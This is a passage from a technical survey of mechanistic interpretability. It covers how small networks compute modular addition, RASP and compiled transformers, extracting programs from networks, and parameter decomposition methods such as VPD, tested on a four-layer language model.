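On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180 degrees, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give their sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

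With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The trained networks therefore add up scores from several frequencies, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). At frequency k = 40, for example, one step turns the angle by 127 degrees, and the neighbours' score drops to −0.61.

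This reading describes the network in terms of frequencies, each shared by many neurons. Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation, removing one frequency at a time from the network's output. Removing a key frequency sharply increased the loss, but removing any of the others did no harm. They also replaced most of the MLP neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines, and the network remained accurate. These tests required running the network, but for this task the data could include every possible input. Knowing the algorithm also let them track its development during training. It formed gradually while accuracy on new questions was still poor, and the network later discarded what it had memorised.

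For a simpler network, a person can write down the weights without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used an MLP with one hidden layer whose units square their weighted sums. In his solution, a hidden unit has a frequency w and two arbitrary shifts, φ₁ and φ₂, and computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

Its expansion contains the term cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). The unit's weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), and multiplying the two gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)) plus other terms. The shifts cancel in the first term, so it is the same for every unit with that frequency. Each of the other terms still contains a shift, so they average out over a wide enough layer if the shifts vary at random from unit to unit.

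With these weights, the network answers every question correctly, and ordinary training finds approximately the same weights. Gromov could not find a similar formula for multiplication, although the network learned multiplication too. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one and extended the solution to sums of many terms. For sums of four numbers modulo 11, the trained weights were again periodic and resembled those given by the formula.

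### One task, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the "clock" is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Zhong and colleagues showed that networks of very similar design often learn another one, the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

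so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 11 + 3 all make 2. Their midpoints lie on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, at distances of 1, 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. A later step only has to recognise the line. The method fails when the numbers are on opposite sides, as in 10 + 4, because the midpoint is then the centre itself, which lies on every such line. Other frequencies have to settle those cases.

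When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, it switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm. A correct reading of one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both give the same answers and differ in only one or two settings.

Other researchers have looked for more general descriptions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replaces the angles with matrices to also cover operations such as combining permutations, and the 2025 paper on a universal algorithm proposes one abstract scheme behind the various solutions for modular addition. Whether clock and pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description keeps. Predicting a network's mistakes requires that detail, because only the pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of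 the circle.

### RASP and compiled transformers

Few tasks reduce to sines and cosines, so a more general approach needs a language that can describe what a transformer does on any task. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. The operation "select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that satisfy a condition, and "aggregate" combines values from the marked positions. Together, "select" and "aggregate" correspond to an attention head, while operations on each position separately correspond to an MLP.

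To count how often each token occurs in the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2, a program can select, for each position, every position that holds the same token. This selects two positions for each 1 and one each for the 5 and the 2, so the counts are 2, 1, 2, 1. The same program works for a sequence of any length.

An induction head takes two steps in RASP, one for each attention head involved. The second step uses the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer. Weiss and colleagues used such dependencies to work out how many layers and heads a program requires, and found that these numbers helped predict what transformers needed when trained on the same tasks.

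Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A compiled transformer is easy to read because, as with McCulloch and Pitts's nets, somebody chose what each part would mean before setting the weights. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and the variables don't interfere with each other. Each attention head attends to exactly the positions that its condition selects, with no gradations.

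*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues expect nobody will ever compile a full language model. They intended Tracr mainly as a source of test cases, since researchers can check an interpretability tool's answer against the original program. Others have used it to generate training examples for models that predict a program from weights. But success on a compiled network is weak evidence that a tool will work on trained ones, because the compiler leaves out the things that make trained weights hard to read.

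### Transformers trained to be printed as Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) constrains transformers during training so that they can be converted into Python programs. The residual stream consists of separate named variables, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training selects which variables each attention head compares and which one it copies. Gradient descent cannot select among discrete options directly, so each selection starts as a mixture of options, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one option. After training, a script can write the Python program from the weights alone, because the constraints fix what each part can mean.

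Friedman and colleagues obtained working programs for several synthetic and real-world tasks. Training worked less well on longer inputs, and for many tasks it failed to find a perfect program, even though they could write one themselves. Some of the learned programs were complicated and unintuitive.

In an October 2026 audit, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained such networks, with up to four layers and 16 heads per layer, on nine tasks. Earlier work had scored each output token separately, but Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives their best network for five of the tasks.

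| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each token's occurrences | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even the counting program, which had a perfect score, contained an error. A solver that searches for counterexamples found that the program answers 6 when the input is seven 4s. The Python code counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at 6 because no training example had required a 7. Lee and colleagues then ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven tokens from a vocabulary of six. It got 42 wrong, all of them containing some token six or seven times. After they added training examples with large counts and retrained five networks, all five answered every sequence correctly.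 The test was exhaustive for sequences of up to seven tokens but did not cover longer ones.

The ranking program was harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should list the tokens from most to least frequent as 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. To fill second place, the program correctly counts four 4s. Its final step then multiplies that count by a learned weight for each candidate, which subtracts 8.584 from the score of 3 but only 1.445 from the score of 4. Without these subtractions, 3 would have won by 15.894 to 15.797. Every line of the code is legible, but the decision comes from adding up learned weights, so the reader still has to interpret numbers. Lee and colleagues could explain particular answers but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

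Forcing the choices to be discrete can also damage the network. At one point in training, an addition network with mixed choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, while the program printed from it got 14.16%. Better training data later raised the score for addition to 76.3%.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) converts a similarly constrained transformer into formulas. It converts the MLPs using symbolic regression, a search for the expression that best reproduces a table of inputs and outputs. The MLPs have so few inputs that the search can return exact arithmetic, such as 2u₁ + u₂.

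### From recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole conversion for recurrent networks with a program called MIPS. It resembles the early methods for extracting automata, but its final product is code. The network has a function f that updates the hidden state h with each new input x, and a function g that computes the output y:

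hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS works in four steps.

1. Train the smallest possible network. The program tries one size after another, with five random starts for each, and looks for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples.
2. Simplify the weights. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, as it does in a residual stream. MIPS uses this freedom to find a basis in which many weights are zero, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
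3. Turn the hidden states into symbols. The program runs the network on data and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. Four tight clusters can stand for two bits, and a regular grid of points can stand for integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Find the formulas. With discrete states, f and g become lookup tables. The program searches for a short logical or arithmetic formula that reproduces each table, and places the formulas in a Python loop.

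One task was to add two binary numbers, given one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. If c and d are the current digits, MIPS returned these two rules:

next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = (b + c + d > 1)

Here a is the digit to output and b is the carry, so the network had learned the method taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues translated the code by hand into Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it adds every pair of 10-digit binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the extracted program and doesn't show that the network agrees with it on every input.

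MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, according to the paper, which prints 32 programs. Most of them are very simple. In 19, the formulas use only addition, subtraction and constants, as in "the number three steps back" or "the sum of the last four numbers". MIPS failed on all five tasks that needed a hidden state of more than seven numbers. The benchmark left out tasks that the recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate of about half is for extracting programs from tiny networks that already work without error.

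A program extracted from a network can be correct and still be hard to understand. For the task "c AND d", MIPS produced a program that carries two bits of memory from step to step and contains a six-clause formula. Working through the cases shows that it always gives the right answer, but a reader would not guess at a glance that it computes AND.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS fails. In some networks, the hidden states nearly form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fits it. This happened for the difference between two absolute values, even though a person could see the intended rule. Other networks store a continuous quantity, so there is no finite set of states to find. This is why MIPS failed on the majority tasks, which ask for the most frequent number so far. It also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and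 on running sums modulo 4 to 8, though it succeeded on modulo 3.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Tracr and Transformer Programs avoid the hard case of ordinary transformers, which are not designed to be readable. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to convert such transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small models with the GPT-2 architecture. Their largest models have four layers, four heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

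The first stage rewrites the whole network in a dialect of RASP. Each path from the tokens or positions through the attention heads becomes a named variable, and products of weight matrices, such as EᵀQᵀKE, become the conditions for "select". The program computes exactly what the network does, provided a fixed linear operation can replace the normalisation step. This stage needs only the weights, but the program is too long for a person to read. For a network with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

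The second stage shortens the program by ablation. It runs the model on sample inputs, removes the lines that make little difference to the output, and tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "equal to" or "one position earlier". The program for finding the most frequent character shrinks to three lines, which count how often each character appears and use the counts as scores. For copying a string of distinct tokens, the method recovers the two steps of an induction head without human help. In a program for sorting numbers, some operations match nothing in the library, and the researchers interpret them from charts of their inputs and outputs.

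Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program matches the network's output at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs. This standard is much looser than the exhaustive check of the counting networks.

They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. The new results largely fit this. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to the longer inputs, and the method could decompile those models. The method failed on the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The researchers also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple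 rules such as "zeros and ones alternate". Models generalised on 14 of them, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on non-generalising models to the models themselves, which probably rely on tangled heuristics that no short program describes. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why decompilation also failed on five languages where the model was perfect at every length. In those cases, a linear operation could not replace the normalisation step. The researchers also took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match only their behaviour on short inputs. This worked for three of the six. A network can therefore be right almost all the time on a simple task without containing a program that this method can find.

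The programs varied less between training runs than the clock and pizza results might suggest. Ten networks trained from different random starts to find the most frequent character all yielded the same program, although pruning had left seven different wiring patterns. However, only one of the ten networks trained to count from one number up to another generalised, and the method could decompile only that one.

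### Trading exactness for scale

The conversions described so far all use small networks. Apart from Friedman and colleagues' real-world tasks, these networks learned tasks with a short, exact rule that the researchers knew in advance, and their tokens were numbers or symbols with plain meanings. In the smallest cases, such as addition modulo 113, a researcher can test every possible input. Most of what a language model learns is unlike these tasks. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular jobs, as induction heads suggest. Proofs of a network's properties based on such readings are also limited to small models.

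Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used code to describe much larger models, but their programs are approximate and are not derived from the weights. They recorded where each attention head attends on simple children's stories, gave a summary to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4), and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. In 1990s terms, this is a pedagogical method applied to one component at a time. The largest model they studied was Llama-3B, which has 672 heads.

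Each function's score is its overlap with the head's real attention, which is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each token divided by the sum of the larger. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one token and 0.2 on another, and the function predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best function for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B. But for 95.8% of the GPT-2 heads, the best function was written for a different head. Many of the functions are evidently generic, and a large share of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token.

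Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the functions. Replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16% or more on average. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching those heads off raised perplexity by about the same amount, so this result is weak evidence about whether the functions describe the heads correctly. The functions did better than switching heads off when more of TinyLlama's heads were replaced, and at every replacement level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. Even a perfect function of this kind would describe only where a head attends, and what the head writes into the residual stream would still come from the original, uninterpreted weights.

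## Splitting a network's weights into simple components

Researchers choose neurons, attention heads and singular directions as units before knowing how a trained network works, and in language models most of these units do several jobs. Transcoders learn their units from data, but a finding about a transcoder may not hold for the network it approximates. Parameter decomposition also learns its units, but builds them from the network's own weights. It writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

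Splitting a network's weights into simple components can work only if the network doesn't use all its weights at once, and there is some reason to think it doesn't. When a ReLU neuron outputs 0, its outgoing weights have no effect on the network's output for that input. Part of a weight matrix may also respond only to a direction in the residual stream that the current text doesn't activate, so an explanation of the current output can leave that part out.

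### Four conditions

Braun and colleagues set four conditions for a good decomposition:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Only a few parts are needed on any one input.
3. Any set of parts that includes the needed ones produces the same output as the full network.
4. Each part is simple.

Two useless decompositions show why all four conditions matter. Treating the whole network as a single part meets every condition except the fourth, while treating each weight as a separate part meets every condition except the second.

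The approach has gone through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output. Each part had as many numbers as the network had weights, so storing 100 parts took 100 times the network's memory. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the later versions, described the earlier methods as too brittle and too computationally demanding to use beyond toy models.

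*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used much smaller parts and tested them by removing random amounts of the ones that seemed unneeded. Unlike its predecessor, it didn't shrink the learned parts, and it was less sensitive to training settings and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. Other researchers used it to find the induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy task, and applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. According to Braun and colleagues, none of these applications checked what happens under the worst possible choice of removals. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds that check, and in May 2026 they used it to decompose a small but complete language model.

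Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025, uses gradients instead of removing parts of the network. For each input, it computes how a small change to each weight would alter the difference between the network's output and a reference output. It then looks for directions in weight space that allow each input's gradient to be reconstructed from only a few of them. The method recovered the known circuits of toy models almost perfectly. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it doesn't establish what would happen if a part were removed entirely.

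### How VPD divides a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a parameter subcomponent. For an input x, it adds (v · x)u to the matrix's output, as in singular value decomposition. But VPD can use more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions needn't be perpendicular, so overlapping features can each have their own subcomponent. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

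This freedom means the same matrix has infinitely many decompositions, just as 5 can be written as 2 + 3 or 9 − 4. VPD chooses among them by testing which subcomponents the model doesn't need.

A second neural network takes the model's activations and makes a first guess at the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that position should make no difference, and 1 means that it has to stay. The network uses the whole text, including later tokens, because a subcomponent may matter at one token only through its effect on a later prediction.

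VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be fully on, fully off or anything in between. With g at 0.6 and r at 0.5, the mask is 0.8. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The masked subcomponents and remainder add up to a new matrix, and VPD runs the model with the new matrices to see whether its predictions change. It measures the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

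### Why removing everything unneeded at once is too weak a test

The obvious test would set every r to 0, which removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once. Suppose that on some input, part A raises a token's score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5.

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Change in the token's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0 |
| None | None | 0 |
| All | None | +5 |
| None | All | −5 |
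| Half | All | −2.5 |

The obvious test checks only the second row, so it would allow the decomposition to label both parts unneeded, even though the network's output depends on each of them. An engineer who trusted that label and deleted A to change some other behaviour would unexpectedly change the output on this input too.

Even decompositions that have nothing to do with the network can pass the weak test. Braun and colleagues describe one with a separate made-up part for every training example, chosen to produce the right output for that example by itself. One more part, whose importance is always 0, contains the original weights minus all the made-up parts, so that everything sums to the original weights. Each example needs exactly one part and the outputs match perfectly, but the result is a lookup table. Switching some of the other parts back on reveals the problem, because they were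 not designed to leave that example's output unchanged.

The stricter requirement also lets us combine explanations of single prompts into one that covers many. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should be enough for both. For the first input, the parts found only in the second set are unneeded parts that happen to be on.

Nobody can try every combination of masks, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* drew r at random. Random draws can miss large errors. If there were 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, with each part worth 1 instead of 5, random masks would typically change the score by about 4, while keeping every A and removing every B would change it by 100. VPD also uses adversarial masks, which it finds by adjusting the values of r by gradient ascent to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible. It trains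 the subcomponents and importances to withstand these masks. In a decomposition trained without adversarial masks, Braun's team could find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a model with superposition, thousands of inactive circuits each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add or subtract 0.01, half of them in each direction. The total is zero, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones changes the score by 50. This doesn't mean the model needs all 10,000 parts to process the input. To stop the adversary from exploiting such chance cancellations, VPD's evaluation makes it use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so the most effective masks target faults that show up on many inputs. During training, the adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the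 next and improves them by three steps each time, which takes less compute than starting over.

### The training losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together on a weighted sum of five losses. Two of them, the KL divergences under random and adversarial masks, are for the third condition. Another is the average of the squared entries of Δ, which is included so that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights without Δ.

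The fourth loss keeps the number of needed subcomponents low. At each token position, it adds up gᵖ over all the subcomponents. The exponent p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls gradually to 0.4. At p = 2, an importance g of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum, so lowering it further barely reduces the loss. At p = 0.4, the same importance adds 0.16, compared with 1 for a fully needed subcomponent. The sum is then closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

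The last loss deals with rank-one matrices that do two jobs. Suppose one subcomponent handles two unrelated tasks, each of which comes up at 100 positions in a batch. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce the fourth loss, because the count is 200 either way. The fifth loss multiplies each subcomponent's gᵖ by

log₂(1 + the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch)

so a subcomponent costs more per use if the model needs it often. The combined version costs 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, while two separate ones cost 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332. Splitting is now cheaper. Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and that no principled general measure exists.

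### A four-layer language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and then applied VPD to its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters. They did not apply VPD to the embedding matrix, which contains the rest and also serves as the unembedding matrix.

VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. A token position needed 205 of them on average, or about nine per matrix, while a matrix of this size can have a rank of 768. This leaves a reader with less to examine for any one input. The full set of subcomponents, however, contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the original weights.

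If the model needed only the 205 components, it should predict text equally well with only those switched on. The table gives the loss on held-out text, with Δ left out in every row except the first. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
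| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the needed subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The resulting model performs as well as the original did roughly an eighth of the way through training. This fraction sounds worse than the rise in loss because a model improves quickly at first and slowly later. Braun and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features) that replaced one layer of GPT-4. The two models differ too much for these figures to show which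 method is better.

Random masks give a lower loss than keeping only the needed subcomponents, probably because they leave the others on at half strength on average. Some of the subcomponents that VPD labels unneeded are evidently still useful.

The adversarial test gave much worse results.

| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
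| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. At 320 steps the adversary causes more than half that much, even though it could only reduce parts that VPD considers unneeded. Some of this divergence may come from the harmless exploitation of interference described above. Nobody knows how much, so the table doesn't show how far the decomposition falls short of what a reader would want.

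### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues trained transcoders for the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting those units. The comparison gave VPD an advantage because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the output of each MLP.

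The team therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. This raised the question of whether each transcoder should receive the original model's residual stream as input, or a stream that already contains the errors of transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace a single MLP.

| Method | Tested with the inputs used in training | Tested with the other kind of input |
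|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the stream with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's clear advantage disappears when the training objectives match. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained and tested on the original stream raised the loss by only 0.23. But they did very badly when the inputs changed, which suggests that they had learned to correct for particular errors and not just to reproduce the MLPs' computation. VPD performed similarly in both tests, perhaps partly because its training masks random subsets of matrices, which exposes it to both situations.

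The researchers also tested how easy the units are to interpret. They gave a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output.

Larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the features found depend on the transcoder size the researcher chose. VPD, by contrast, used between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents at capacities from half to four times the standard amount. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't fill spare capacity with ever narrower subcomponents.

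In a second, less convincing check, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the directions the two units write. But when the team ran VPD several times from different random starts, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore have no close match in another run, and that alone would make multiple matches rare.

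The average similarity between runs was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, with the read and write directions taken together, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Unrelated subcomponents would score only about 0.01. Two people who decomposed the same weights could thus get noticeably different lists of parts. Braun's team suggests that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, a reader can still use any one of them, but shouldn't treat its parts as the mechanisms that training produced.

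### Attention spread over several heads

VPD works on attention matrices as well as MLPs, and it doesn't assume that each head does a separate job. A query subcomponent reads one direction of the stream and writes to all the heads in its layer. Together with a key subcomponent, it contributes to a head's query-key product the term

v_q (u_qᵀ R u_k) v_kᵀ

where R is the rotation that rotary position encoding applies for a given distance between tokens. The number in brackets gives the strength of the interaction between the two subcomponents in that head at that distance. In the model's second layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in use, so a reader has 720 pairs to consider.

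One of these pairs interacts strongly in several heads when the tokens are close together, and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. Both subcomponents in the pair are important on more than 96% of tokens. When Braun and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference. One head in the layer looks like a standard "previous token" head, but the computation extends well beyond that head. Another pair comes close to a rule that can be stated in words, which is to detect phrases like "it is". Its key subcomponent responds to "it", and its query subcomponent responds to certain forms of verbs such as "to be".

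These readings depend partly on data. To find the sign of an interaction, Braun's team had to know whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative on real text. The short descriptions of what subcomponents respond to were written by a language model from up to 30 text examples per subcomponent, and the team found that some descriptions missed the main pattern.

### "The princess lost her crown"

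After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, the researchers learned a new set of importances for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents across the three tokens. They then drew a graph of how strongly each subcomponent influences the others.

In the strongest path, two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and one of them is also active on women's names and other text about women, though also in unrelated contexts. The fourth layer's attention generally attends to the previous token, so it carries this information to "lost". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that writes the result at "lost", the model's top prediction became "his". The other main path starts from "lost" itself. It responds to verbs and, in the third layer's MLP, raises the scores of pronouns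 that could come next.

The team also learned importances without random or adversarial masks, instead removing everything outside the chosen set. Six subcomponents were then enough, and they were nearly the same as the main ones in the two paths.

| Masks applied to the other subcomponents | "her", keeping 150 | "her", keeping 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used directly as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
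| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The adversarial test reveals that the small set is an incomplete explanation. The set also gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is another reason for doubt. Its six subcomponents promote "her" but leave out whatever else in the model favours other words. The larger set is better but still incomplete, since even an adversary limited to four steps lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443. Braun's team didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents, so they have a readable outline of the two main paths and a long list of other contributors.

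The same analysis of "The prince lost" kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which had also appeared at the same positions for the princess sentence. The path for femaleness was missing. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They take this as a hint that the model predicts the male pronoun by default.

A bracket-closing example supports adversarial masks more directly. The model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowers this to 0.015. When the researchers removed them from the set of subcomponents they had kept, adversarial masks gave 0.021, close to the true effect. When they used importances directly as masks, the probability stayed at about 1, which would wrongly suggest that this part of the model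 is irrelevant. Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work on finding circuits has the same fault, because most of it removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way.

The strengths in these graphs have a limitation of their own. The influence of one subcomponent on another is

(slope of the later activation with respect to the earlier one) × (earlier activation) × (earlier importance)

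with all routes through other subcomponents blocked. The slope holds only near the current input. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens and a subcomponent contributes the whole of a 7-point lead for one of them. That token gets 99.9% of the attention, and because the proportion has almost reached its maximum, the slope is only about 0.0009. The formula gives an influence of 0.006, but removing the subcomponent would cut the proportion to 50%. The graph also doesn't include the functions that connect its nodes, so nobody could compute the model's output from it.

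### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

Someone who has read a part of a program correctly should be able to change it and predict the result. The researchers looked for subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They found six in the third layer's MLP output matrix and chose one. They then replaced its write direction u with a multiple of the direction that the unembedding matrix uses for the token "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. In symbols, the new matrix is

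W′ = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

where d is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because v · x is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon.

The edit raised the probability of "o" after emoticon openings as intended, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, the team trained small low-rank additions to the same matrix by gradient descent. With only ten training examples, these additions had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, they had fewer on both. Braun and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit's success confirms that they had read this subcomponent correctly, but doesn't show how many others could be edited this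 way.

### Is the method ready for larger models?

When Braun and colleagues announced the work, they wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Their results remove one important doubt, since the method now works on a whole language model trained on ordinary text, including its attention layers. They are more cautious in the paper, where they call the model small and list better adversaries and better importance networks among the improvements that would help with scaling.

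The amount of computation required is one reason for caution. Going by its published sizes, the importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model. By a rough count, decomposing the model therefore took more computation than training it. Several settings also need careful tuning for each new model, and the team expects larger models to need bigger importance networks and possibly more adversarial steps. As one way to reduce the computation, they suggest decomposing a model only with respect to a narrow set of texts.

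A more basic limitation is that VPD depends on data. The subcomponents are made of weights and, once found, are the same for every input, but VPD finds them by running the model on text. A large neural network that nobody has interpreted estimates which ones matter on a given input, and its estimates could be wrong on text unlike the Pile. Braun's team hopes that reading parameters will make it easier to predict how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but hasn't tested VPD for this.

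It is also unclear whether the explanations will be short enough to read. A commenter on Braun and colleagues' announcement doubted that transformers are very sparse, and the use of 150 subcomponents to explain one pronoun after three words gives some support to that doubt. The hope is that many prompts share the same parts, as the prince and princess prompts largely did, so that a reader would need to understand each part only once. That depends on combining explanations, which requires adversarial robustness. Braun and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough, or how much robustness is needed.

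## Training networks with few connections

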